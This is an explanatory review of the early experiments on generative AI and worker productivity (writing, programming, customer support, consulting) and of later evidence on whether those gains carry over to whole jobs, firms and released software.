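# Do the early experiments on generative AI and productivity generalize?

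## What the four studies did and found

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Most of the tools that office workers use run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. When these tools reached workplaces in the early 2020s, researchers began to measure how they affected the speed and quality of work. Four early studies became the standard references, one each on professional writing, programming, customer support and management consulting. All four found sizeable average gains, and their results shaped what people expected AI to do for workers in general.

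The four studies covered particular tasks, particular workers and AI tools from 2020 to 2023, so their figures do not measure the effects of current tools. It is unclear whether the pattern they found holds for other work, other people, longer periods and newer tools.

A study has internal validity if it correctly measures an effect in its own setting, and external validity if the effect also holds for other people, tasks, places, times or tools. Random assignment helps with internal validity. If a coin flip decides who gets the AI tool, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, so a large gap in their later work can be attributed to the tool. But random assignment doesn't make the people or tasks in the study representative of others.

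There is a simple rule for carrying a result from one setting to another. Sort the work into types of task and worker, find the effect for each type, and weight each effect by how common that type is in the new setting:

effect in the new setting = sum over all types of (share of the type there × effect for the type)

Suppose AI cuts the time for drafting documents by 40%, and drafting takes up a quarter of the hours in some job. If AI saves no time on the other three quarters, it saves 0.25 × 40%, or 10%, of total working time. A study's average effect is also a weighted average, with weights set by the study's own mix of tasks and workers. Estimating the effect for a different job means replacing those weights, so the procedure is called reweighting.

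The rule works only if the effect on each type of work is the same in the study and the new job. If drafts in the new job need careful fact-checking and those in the study did not, 40% is the wrong number to use, and adjusting the shares won't correct it. The rule also can't be applied to a type of work that no study measured.

### Two short experiments on single tasks

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Between January 27 and February 21, 2023, each participant did two writing assignments of 20 to 30 minutes suited to their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the two assignments, a randomly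 chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, and learned that they could use it on the second one. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for technical documents, so that both groups had the same inconvenience of signing up for software.

Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 in bonuses for quality. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. On the second assignment, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher.

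These figures describe the effect of being offered ChatGPT, which differs somewhat from the effect of using it, because about 80% of the people offered it took it up and some 10 to 20% of the control group used it anyway. Both shrink the measured difference between the groups, so Noy and Zhang treat their estimates as lower bounds on the effect of use. More people dropped out of the ChatGPT group than the control group (11% against 6%), but the results were robust to the standard checks for uneven dropout. The experiment reliably measures the effect of this tool on these tasks.

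A third of the treatment group said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Most of those who did edit spent very little time on it, and graders gave the users' work no higher marks than raw ChatGPT output. The experiment therefore came close to measuring how well ChatGPT did these assignments by itself. The results could be quite different in jobs where the software cannot finish the work alone.

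The largest of the famous percentages comes from an experiment in which programmers wrote a single small program. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests lines of code and whole functions while a programmer types. They advertised on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and sent out 166 offers, which 95 programmers accepted. They randomly assigned 45 of them to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. Those who finished had six years of coding experience on average, and most were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan.

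Participants had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, a program that reads a request for a page and returns either the page or an error code. Both groups could search the internet as usual. Their time was measured up to the point when their code first passed all twelve automatic tests that came with the assignment. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The experiment ran from May 15 to June 20, 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale.

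Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 21% to 89%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey, so the comparison leaves out 10 of the 45 programmers with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without. Random assignment does not rule out bias from these dropouts, and the bias could run either way. For instance, Copilot may have helped some slow programmers finish who would otherwise have quit, which would make the measured gain too small. Four people in the control group took more than 300 minutes, though Peng and colleagues report that the result holds without them. They did not measure code quality beyond the tests. Two of the four authors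 worked at GitHub, which makes Copilot, and a third worked at its parent company, Microsoft.

### A rollout inside a working firm

Both of those experiments took people out of their jobs for an hour or two. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents through months of ordinary work and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. (The 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave 5,179 agents and 14%, and those figures still circulate.)

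The agents answered technical questions by text chat for a large company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. About 89% of them worked outside the US, mainly in the Philippines. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an older model than the one behind ChatGPT. It was trained further on the company's chats, with more weight on those of its best agents. It suggested replies in real time and linked to internal documents, and agents decided whether to use the suggestions and links. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets. Managers estimated that the bonuses made up 20 to 40% of take-home pay.

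The study used a staggered rollout, not a randomized experiment. Workers got the tool at different dates, so researchers could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting or never got it. The rollout took place mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Colleagues on the same team got the tool at different times because agents first needed a three-hour training session, only two people could teach it, and the company had capped its budget. Within a team, the average share of agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. In all, 1,636 agents received the tool.

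The raw averages show why a plain comparison would mislead. Agents who never got the tool resolved 1.7 issues an hour, and agents who had it resolved 2.5. But that second group had already been resolving 2.0 before the tool arrived, so part of the gap reflects who got access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in an agent's output after getting the tool and subtracts the change over the same months among agents without it. In their notation, for agent *i* in month *t*:

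*y*(*i*,*t*) = *δ*(*t*) + *α*(*i*) + *β*·AI(*i*,*t*) + *γ*·*X*(*i*,*t*) + error

Here *y* is issues resolved per hour. The term *δ* accounts for anything that affects all agents in a given month, such as tax season. The term *α* accounts for permanent differences between agents, and *X* accounts for an agent's time on the job, since people improve with practice. AI equals one once the agent has the tool and zero before, so *β* is the effect of access. With these controls, *β* is 0.30 issues an hour, or 15.2% of the earlier average of 1.97. Without the controls for individual agents and their experience, it is 0.47, or 23.9%. The gain appeared in the first month, grew a little in the second and then held steady. Customer satisfaction did not change noticeably.

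These estimates depend on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the tool. Managers chose who went to training and when. *α* accounts for any tendency to favor strong agents, but not for a tendency to favor agents who were about to improve anyway. To test for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own start date with the date the first member of the agent's team got access, which depends much less on a manager's opinion of one person. The estimated effect on resolutions rose to 0.55 an hour, while the effects on chat length and chats per hour barely changed. This counts against favoritism as the source of the gain, but it also shows that the exact figure depends a good deal on the method.

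The company also ran a small randomized pilot in August 2020, with about 50 workers, and gave the tool to roughly half of them. The researchers did not have the control group's records, so they compared the workers who got the tool with all other agents who lacked it. This comparison loses most of the benefit of randomization, so it is only mildly reassuring that the results resembled the main ones.

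### Consultants on two sets of tasks

Of the four studies, only the consulting study included work that the researchers expected AI to do badly. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, worked with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consulting firm. BCG invited its consultants to spend five hours on the experiment. According to the paper's 2023 draft, 852 filled in the enrollment survey and 758 completed everything, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Three of the nine authors worked at BCG, and the firm collected the data.

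The researchers divided these volunteers between two sets of tasks. 385 of them developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that ran from brainstorming and market segmentation to a press release. The other 373 worked on a strategy case, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had tested both in advance to make sure that AI could handle the shoe project and would do poorly on the brand case without guidance.

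Each consultant first did a similar task without AI and was then randomly assigned to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Both AI groups used GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023, when it was OpenAI's best model. Consultants who made an honest effort earned a credit toward their annual bonus, but the bottom 5% lost it. Supervisors were told who was in the top 20%.

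On the shoe project, consultants in the control group completed 82% of the steps, while the two AI groups completed 91% and 93%, an overall increase of 12.2%. Nobody could leave early, so the researchers measured speed by how soon people reached the final question. Those with AI got there 25.1% faster. Human graders scored the work from 1 to 10. The control group averaged 4.4, and scores were 29.9% higher with GPT-4 alone and 33.9% higher with GPT-4 and the prompting guide, or about 32% higher overall.

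Many readers will remember a bigger number from the 2023 draft, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues put the quality gain at "more than 40%". Ethan Mollick, a co-author, repeated 40% in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, on the day the draft was released, and the figure spread from there. The 2026 journal version gives 32%, which is the figure to use.

In the brand case, by contrast, the consultants did worse with AI. Without it, 84.5% picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting guide. The average drop across the two AI groups was 19 percentage points. The journal abstract mistakenly gives this as "19%", but the relative decline, from 84.5% to about 65%, is some 23%. The guide seems to have lowered accuracy further, though the evidence for this is weak (significant only at the 10% level).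 The consultants with AI also finished sooner, and graders who did not know the right answer found their recommendations clearer and more persuasive. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) attributes the drop in accuracy to over-reliance on GPT-4, which read the spreadsheet correctly but missed the clue in the interviews.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that look about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. AI had opposite effects on the shoe project and the brand case, so under the reweighting rule, its effect on a consultant's whole week depends on how much of each type of task the week contains. The experiment does not provide those shares, and its single case beyond the frontier is weak evidence about other tasks there.

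### Four percentages on one scale

The headline figures are not directly comparable because they use different measures. "55.8% faster" in the programming experiment means 55.8% less time per program, so a programmer who kept up that pace would write about 2.3 times as many programs in a day. The 15% in customer support is a gain in output per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours. Expressed as time saved, the results are about 56% for the programming experiment, 40% for the writing assignments, 25% for the shoe project and 12% for customer support.

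The gains may shrink as tasks become more like real work, but four studies cannot establish that. The customer support study also used the oldest model, ran the longest and had the least control over which tasks came up, and the average in each study hides differences between stronger and weaker workers. With so many differences, we can't tell which one explains the smaller effect.

| Study | Task | Workers | Duration | Tool | Outcome measure |
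|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Two short pieces of professional writing | 453 professionals on Prolific | 20 to 30 minutes per task, early 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Time taken; grades from 1 to 7 |
| Peng and colleagues | One web server in JavaScript | 95 freelancers on Upwork | One assignment, May to June 2022 | GitHub Copilot (Codex) | Time until the code passed twelve tests |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Technical support by chat | 5,172 agents at one firm, 89% outside the US | Months of ordinary work, rollout mainly in late 2020 and early 2021 | Reply suggestions (GPT-3) | Issues resolved per hour |
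| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | A shoe project in 18 steps, or one brand strategy case | 758 BCG consultants | About five hours, 2023 | Chat assistant (GPT-4) | Steps completed, speed and graded quality; correct answer on the brand case |

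## Three views on how far the results carry

Economists who accept the early results still disagree about what they imply for other workers. Some think the gains hold broadly, because later studies in other settings also found gains. Others think the experiments overstated the gains by testing AI on work that suits it. A third group thinks the experiments understated them, because they used early tools in firms that had barely changed how they worked. These views are partly compatible, since an experiment from 2023 could overstate what AI did for the average job that year and still understate what it will do by 2030.

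### The gains are broadly real

The best argument that the early results generalize is that so many studies agree. A fluke in one experiment should not keep turning up in dozens of others run by different people with different methods. Coupé and Wu (2025) combined the results of 45 papers in a meta-analysis, *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*. Going by the abstracts, 31 papers found that AI raised productivity, 12 found mixed effects and two found no significant effect. Coupé and Wu could express the results of 41 papers as percentage changes, and 83% of the resulting 1,161 estimates were positive. The papers covered work as varied as coding, customer support, advertising design, tutoring and running a start-up. The economist Alex Imas reviewed the evidence through March 2026 in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and also judged it mixed but leaning heavily toward gains.

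Noy and Zhang surveyed their participants two months after the experiment. Of those who had been offered ChatGPT, 42% had used it in their real jobs in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group. People rarely keep using a tool that doesn't help at all, so this suggests that ChatGPT was of some use in their jobs, but the survey didn't measure how much it helped.

The size of the average gain is less certain than its direction. The simple mean of the estimates is 26.2%. If every study measured the same true effect, the most precise estimates should get nearly all the weight, and the average would drop to 1.5%. That assumption is hard to believe when the papers cover both software and short stories, so Coupé and Wu let the true effect differ between studies. They also allowed for estimates from the same paper tending to be similar. This gives their preferred average of 16.7%.

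Publication bias may also inflate the average. If researchers and journals favor striking results, small and noisy studies will tend to appear only when they find large effects. The usual correction is to estimate how the reported effects rise with their standard errors (a measure of noise), then calculate the effect expected from a study with no noise. Coupé and Wu's average fell to 7.4% when they used the standard error itself, but stayed at 16.7% when they used its square. They follow the usual practice of preferring the squared version once the first test has found an effect, and conclude that publication bias is probably not a major factor. The lower number deserves more weight than they give it. In the version that produces it, noisier estimates are significantly larger, and that version also fits the data better on the measure Coupé and Wu used to choose between their averages.

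Even an exact average would be a poor forecast for a new workplace. Coupé and Wu calculate that 99.9% of the variation between estimates reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Some of this comes from the tasks, workers and tools, and some from how each study defined productivity. Suppose AI raises output by 40% in half of all workplaces and lowers it by 6% in the other half. The average is 17%, but no workplace gets that result. With more studies, a manager would have a more precise average but still wouldn't know which half their firm is in.

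Coupé and Wu tried to explain the spread by comparing experiments with other studies, software with other sectors, ChatGPT with other tools, and measures of quantity with measures of quality. The last difference was the largest, with gains of about 22.5% in quantity and 8% in quality, but none of the four was statistically significant.

Published studies also aren't a representative sample of jobs, because researchers go where firms will let them in and where they can count the output. Coupé and Wu collected papers sensibly, finding 30 by searching two databases and another 15 through reference lists and social media. But 13 of the 41 studies, close to a third, were about coding, while computer and mathematical occupations make up 7.6% of US employment, according to a figure Imas cites. Twenty-three of the studies were about ChatGPT. The 17% average is therefore weighted toward what researchers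 chose to study.

### The studies overstate the gains

Noy and Zhang guessed that the direct effects of ChatGPT in the real economy "will be somewhat lower" than in their experiment. Their assignments called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which they describe as arguably ChatGPT's central strength. Participants did not need to know anything about a particular company, and the facts did not have to be exactly right. The instructions were short and complete enough to serve as a prompt, while instructions at work are often vague. At work, somebody also has to check the facts. Noy and Zhang left fact-checking out because it would have made the tasks feel artificial or cost too much to grade.

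The follow-up surveys fit this guess. After two weeks, people who used ChatGPT in their jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 among users in the experiment. About a third of non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their company or customers. But Noy and Zhang did not expect the gains to vanish. Workers can type in the missing context, firms can build customized versions, and the measured time savings were large enough to leave time for some checking.

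*The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Acemoglu (2025), makes a more general version of the argument. He distinguishes between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. In an easy task, a simple rule connects the action to the result, and anyone can see whether the result is good. In a hard task, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. He associates easy tasks with verbs such as compute, draft, transcribe and classify, and hard tasks with verbs such as advise, diagnose, hire and care. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, gives diagnosing a persistent cough as an example of a hard task. Acemoglu argues that the early evidence comes from easy tasks and that gains on hard ones will be smaller.

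If he is right, the problem comes from how experiments work, not just from the choice of a few convenient tasks. Researchers need a clear measure of success to run an experiment, and having one is also part of what makes a task easy for AI. Even experiments with perfect internal validity would then tend to study the tasks with the largest gains.

The line between easy and hard is difficult to draw in practice, though. Acemoglu sorted thousands of tasks with a statistical model trained partly on 500 that his team had labeled by hand. The model gave writing reports or academic papers about climate research a 67% chance of being easy, which he thinks understates the difficulty. "Diagnose" is on his hard list, but in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Imas summarizes, AI support cut the number of mammogram readings by 44% while the number of cancers found rose from 262 to 338. Mammography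 has a fairly clear outcome, so it may count as easy under his definition, but then the verb is a bad guide to a task's difficulty. The brand case given to the BCG consultants also seems easy by that definition, because it had one right answer, yet using GPT-4 made the consultants less likely to find it.

Coupé and Wu's data only partly support this view. They found a stronger correlation between AI use and productivity in experiments than in studies of events such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, but no clear difference in percentage productivity gains.

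### The studies understate the gains

Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the range of knowledge work that AI can do as uneven and expanding. If they are right, the brand case shows where the frontier was in the spring of 2023, and a better model might get it right.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested whether better models save people more time. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. Merali attributes 56% of the improvement to more computing power in training and 44% to better algorithms, and suggests that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade.

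The experiment is good evidence that a productivity estimate based on one model goes out of date. It is much weaker evidence for the 20% figure, which depends on the trend lasting and the gains spreading across the economy. The gains were also smaller in agentic work, where the model has to use tools, than in analysis. This matters because firms are now adopting agents.

The other half of the argument is about firms. The early studies mostly gave people a tool and left their jobs as they were. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, see suggestive evidence that generative AI is a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Most inventions raise productivity growth only until everybody has them, but a general purpose technology continues to raise it through new products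 and new ways of organizing a business. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't measure these later gains.

Reorganizing is also expensive, and firms bear the costs before they see the gains. Imas cites the "productivity J-curve" described by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which measured productivity falls before it rises because firms put time and money into training and new processes that official statistics do not count as output. He also summarizes a study of over 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4% on average. Each extra percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 percentage points to the gain.

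The weakness of the J-curve argument is that small measured gains never count against it, since we would see them early in a boom as well as if the true gains were small. National statistics have not settled the matter. Imas reports that in early 2026 Brynjolfsson saw an AI takeoff in US productivity data, and that Jason Furman, previously a skeptic, came to agree. Imas also sees signs of a gain from AI in the revised figures, but cautions that they are not conclusive.

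### From two studies to a national forecast

Acemoglu used the early experiments to forecast AI's effect on the whole US economy. His method is the reweighting rule with a single type of task. It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) equals the affected tasks' share of GDP times the average cost saving on those tasks.

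He estimated the saving by averaging the 40% from Noy and Zhang with the 14% in the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which gives 27%. Strictly, 14% more issues per hour means about 12% less time, so 26% would be closer. He left out the 55.8% from Peng and colleagues because their task was unusually well defined and Copilot had extensive training on such code.

The 27% is a saving on labor costs only, so Acemoglu multiplied it by labor's share of costs. He used 0.57 for that share in an early draft and 0.535 in the published paper, where the figure reflects the industries that contain the exposed tasks. Coupé and Wu describe the 0.57 as the share of jobs exposed to AI, which is a different quantity. Acemoglu accounts for exposure separately, through the share of the economy affected.

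That share is 4.6%, the product of two numbers. Acemoglu took ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks language models and software built on them could do, and found that the exposed tasks accounted for 20% of the national wage bill. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying everything together:

early draft: 0.27 × 0.57 × 0.046 ≈ 0.0071, or about 0.7%

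published paper: 0.27 × 0.535 × 0.046 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

These are totals for the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered the forecast to 0.53% by classing about 27% of the exposed work as hard and assuming a labor saving of 7% on it. No study measured that 7%. He halved the 14% found in customer support because he expected most hard tasks to be harder than customer support.

The table shows what happens to the forecast if only the labor saving changes.

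| Source of the labor saving | Saving | Ten-year gain with 0.57 | Ten-year gain with 0.535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's two studies | 27% | 0.71% | 0.66% |
| The same two plus Peng and colleagues | 36% | 0.94% | 0.89% |
| Coupé and Wu, preferred average | 17% | 0.45% | 0.42% |
| Coupé and Wu, lower estimate | 7.4% | 0.19% | 0.18% |

Coupé and Wu's averages combine speed and quality, so they are not exact substitutes for a cost saving. Still, the forecast varies by a factor of almost five depending on which studies are used.

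There is even less evidence for the 23%. It comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and Acemoglu applied it to all exposed tasks because he had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI. He calls this "not an innocuous step". If firms used AI on all exposed tasks within ten years, the published formula would give 2.9%.

AI progress has made most of these inputs outdated. The 27% comes from tools that ran on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The ratings behind the 20% date from the time of GPT-4, and Acemoglu counted a task as zero if AI could affect half or less of its activities. The 23% does not account for agents such as Claude Code, which can debug and test a program by themselves, according to Baily and colleagues. Labor's share of costs is the only input that does not depend on how good AI was at the time. Acemoglu thought slow adoption might make even 0.66% too high, noting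 that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. By March 2026 about 17% of US firms were using it, according to Baily and colleagues. Current inputs would probably raise the forecast, but 0.66% is far below Merali's 20%.

### Where the views part

The disagreement is about tasks, workers, time and tools. People dispute whether savings on drafting or coding survive in a job that also includes meetings, reviews and judgment calls. The gains may also depend on who the workers are. Of the 26 papers in Coupé and Wu's collection that compared workers by skill or experience, 16 found the largest gains among the less skilled or less experienced, so a firm full of veterans might get much less than the average. Gains may grow over time as people learn to use AI better and firms reorganize around it, or they may fade. It is also unclear how much of what was found with chatbots and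 code suggestions applies to agents that do the work themselves.

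## Do gains on selected tasks carry over to whole jobs and finished products?

Drafting press releases is only part of a marketer's job, and writing code is only part of producing a usable program. How much of the early gains on such tasks carries over to whole jobs and finished products depends on how typical the tested tasks were and on what happens to the work after the task is done.

### How researchers chose the tasks

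Noy and Zhang needed short assignments that they could explain in full to anonymous people online, so the tasks required no knowledge of a particular company. Most participants had done similar tasks before and rated them as realistic, so the assignments were a real part of the job, but they were limited to work that a short prompt can describe.

A third of the non-users later said that ChatGPT was no use in their job, and they made up roughly a quarter of everyone surveyed. They could have saved 40% of their time in the experiment and still gained nothing at work. The other non-users had no account, didn't know about ChatGPT, or worked where it was banned or usually unavailable, so we can learn little from their answers about how useful it would have been.

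The pay scheme also favored using ChatGPT. Participants earned bonuses for good generic writing and lost nothing by finishing early. Noy and Zhang point out that office workers, who hope for promotion and fear dismissal, may do better by visibly working hard or developing a personal style.

The web server that Peng and colleagues assigned was even easier to specify, since twelve tests defined success. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, points out in a 2024 review that researchers wrote the tasks in the early experiments, and that the language model could do many of them with little or no help from the worker. Customer support is the exception, because customers decided which problems the agents handled. But the agents all supported one company's software, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that AI suggestions may be more or less valuable where products change quickly.

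Senior staff at BCG designed both consulting tasks, and the firm uses some versions of them to screen job applicants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues revised the tasks several times until each fell on the intended side of the frontier in pretests. For the brand case, they wanted a problem that consultants would solve well but that AI would get wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions, the spreadsheet and the interviews.

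Because the researchers picked the tasks this way, the experiment shows that access to AI can make skilled people worse at realistic work, but not how often this happens. Tasks like the brand case might make up one in fifty consulting tasks or one in three.

### What the graders measured

The size of a quality gain also depends on what graders look at. When MBA students graded the answers to all 18 questions in the shoe project, the gains were 30% without the prompting guide and 34% with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues then asked five design students with footwear experience to rate the individual shoe ideas from the first question on creativity alone. By that measure, the gains were 12% and 14%.

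The smaller gains seem to come from rating single ideas on creativity, not from the graders' expertise. Three of the same design students also graded the answers to all 18 questions and found gains of about 36% and 39%, more than the MBA students had found.

Percentage gains on a rating scale are hard to interpret because they depend on the baseline score and on where the scale starts. When GPT-4 graded the shoe project, the gains were 1.2 and 1.3 points, close to the 1.3 and 1.5 points from the human graders. But GPT-4 gave the control group 7.1 out of 10, where the humans gave 4.4, so its gains came to only 17% and 19%. Renumbering the human scale to run from 0 to 9 would turn the 34% gain into 44%, even though the graders' judgments would be the same.

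In the brand case, AI raised scores for clarity and persuasiveness but lowered the share of correct answers. Scores were 18% higher with GPT-4 alone and 25% higher when consultants also had the prompting guide. Even among consultants who picked the wrong brand, those with AI scored higher. Without a correct answer to check, the experiment would have recorded a gain. This is a reason to be cautious about the 18% rise in grades that Noy and Zhang found, since their assignments did not require precise facts.

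### From one program to a developer's job

Researchers have tested GitHub Copilot both in an experiment and in ordinary work, so the results can be compared. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) analyzed randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the trials, giving some developers Copilot before the rest. The developers did their normal jobs, and those with access completed 26% more tasks.

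Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in completed tasks, while Peng and colleagues found a 55.8% reduction in time. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours cuts the time per task by only about 21%, so the difference between the two results is larger than the gap between 26% and 55.8%.

Both estimates are noisy. The standard error in the company trials is 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46% more tasks, or 6% to 32% less time per task. The range for the web server task starts at 21% less time, so the two ranges overlap and part of the gap could be chance. The results also varied between the three companies.

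The reweighting rule could explain the rest of the gap. Suppose Copilot cut the time for ordinary coding by 55.8%, as it did for the web server, and saved no time on meetings, reviews or anything else. Coding would then have to take up about 37% of a developer's hours for the overall saving to be 21%. But the trials don't establish that share. Copilot may also have helped less with the companies' own code than with a standard web server, in which case the share could be higher.

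The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* groups these trials with the customer support study because both were staggered rollouts. The two workplace results amount to time savings of 21% and 12%, compared with 25% to 56% in the experiments on assigned tasks. This comparison mixes tools and occupations, but it fits Noy and Zhang's guess that gains would be somewhat lower in real jobs.

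### From code to released software

Completing more tasks does not guarantee more finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A developer writes lines of code and saves related changes as a "commit", then opens a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. Eventually someone packages the project as a release that people can install.

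Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer who did not, rather than assigning the tools at random. They used the second developer's activity from exactly one year earlier, because a control group from the same year would probably have included people who used AI without leaving a public trace. Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. They found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but a 23% rise in commits for Docker, a tool for packaging software. The rise for AI agents was several times larger.

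The widely quoted results are 180% more commits and 30% more releases. No single group of developers experienced both. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of tool separately, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and added up the results:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (adopted in 2022) | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
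| Agents that work alongside the developer (2025) | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Agents that work autonomously (2025) | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not estimated |
| Sum | +1,628% | +179% | +148% | +30% |

The 180% increase in commits includes autonomous agents, but the 30% increase in releases does not, because those agents cannot publish releases themselves. Without them, the increase in commits is 145%. For autocomplete, the kind of tool that Peng and colleagues tested, the increases are 36% for commits and 10% for releases.

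The release estimates are also less reliable than the others. They cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, about a quarter of the autocomplete group. The estimate for agents that work alongside the developer is 20% overall, but it ranges from 29% among people who adopted Claude Code to almost nothing among those who adopted GitHub's agent or OpenAI's Codex. And a count of releases gives a minor fix the same weight as a major new version, so it would miss any increase in what each release contains.

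Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to weak links, the steps that AI does not speed up. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI cuts coding time in half. The project then takes 15% less time, and a team that stays busy can finish about 18% more projects. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 70% of the work would remain, so the team could finish at most 43% more. The example assumes that programmers can spend the hours they save on design, testing and review. If a separate team does the reviewing and is already at full capacity, faster coding only lengthens the queue for review.

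Their model makes this precise. At each stage, the output of the previous stage combines with human effort, which stays the same. If the incoming work grows by a factor *A*, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

[*θ*·*A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how strongly the stage's output depends on the incoming work, and *σ* is how easily incoming work can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. With these values, doubling the code leads to 43% more files changed, 25% more commits, 17% more pull requests, 11% more projects and 8% more releases. An unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

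The model fits the autocomplete results fairly well, but this is weak evidence for it because Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to match five numbers. They themselves call the model highly stylized. Some of the drop may come from how output is measured. AI agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the line count, although the researchers note that the drop also appears with autocomplete, where developers accept or reject each suggestion. Releases come later than the code they contain, so 30 weeks may be too short to see the full effect.

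They also looked at whether more software reached users. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Growth was slower on Google's store for Android phones, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

The phrase "no increase in total usage" in the paper's abstract covers only new apps in their first three months. Total ratings or downloads for each month's new apps over that period stayed flat or fell. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. These trends have no control group, so something other than AI may have contributed to them.

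### Evidence from inside firms

Public projects and app stores leave out most of the software that businesses write for themselves or sell to one another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Records on 802 developers show that the company had roughly reached the target by April 2026.

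He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as in the customer support study, to estimate the effect of adopting AI. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in a given month, pull requests reached about 1.5 times their earlier level.

The added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, which suggests that people weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. Even within one company, the gain depended heavily on which code people worked on. Most of it came in repositories created since 2022, and there was barely any in older ones.

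With the extra code, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Software soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but this measure would not detect slower problems, such as code that nobody on the team understands. Pull requests are also an intermediate step, so doubling them does not mean that customers got twice as much.

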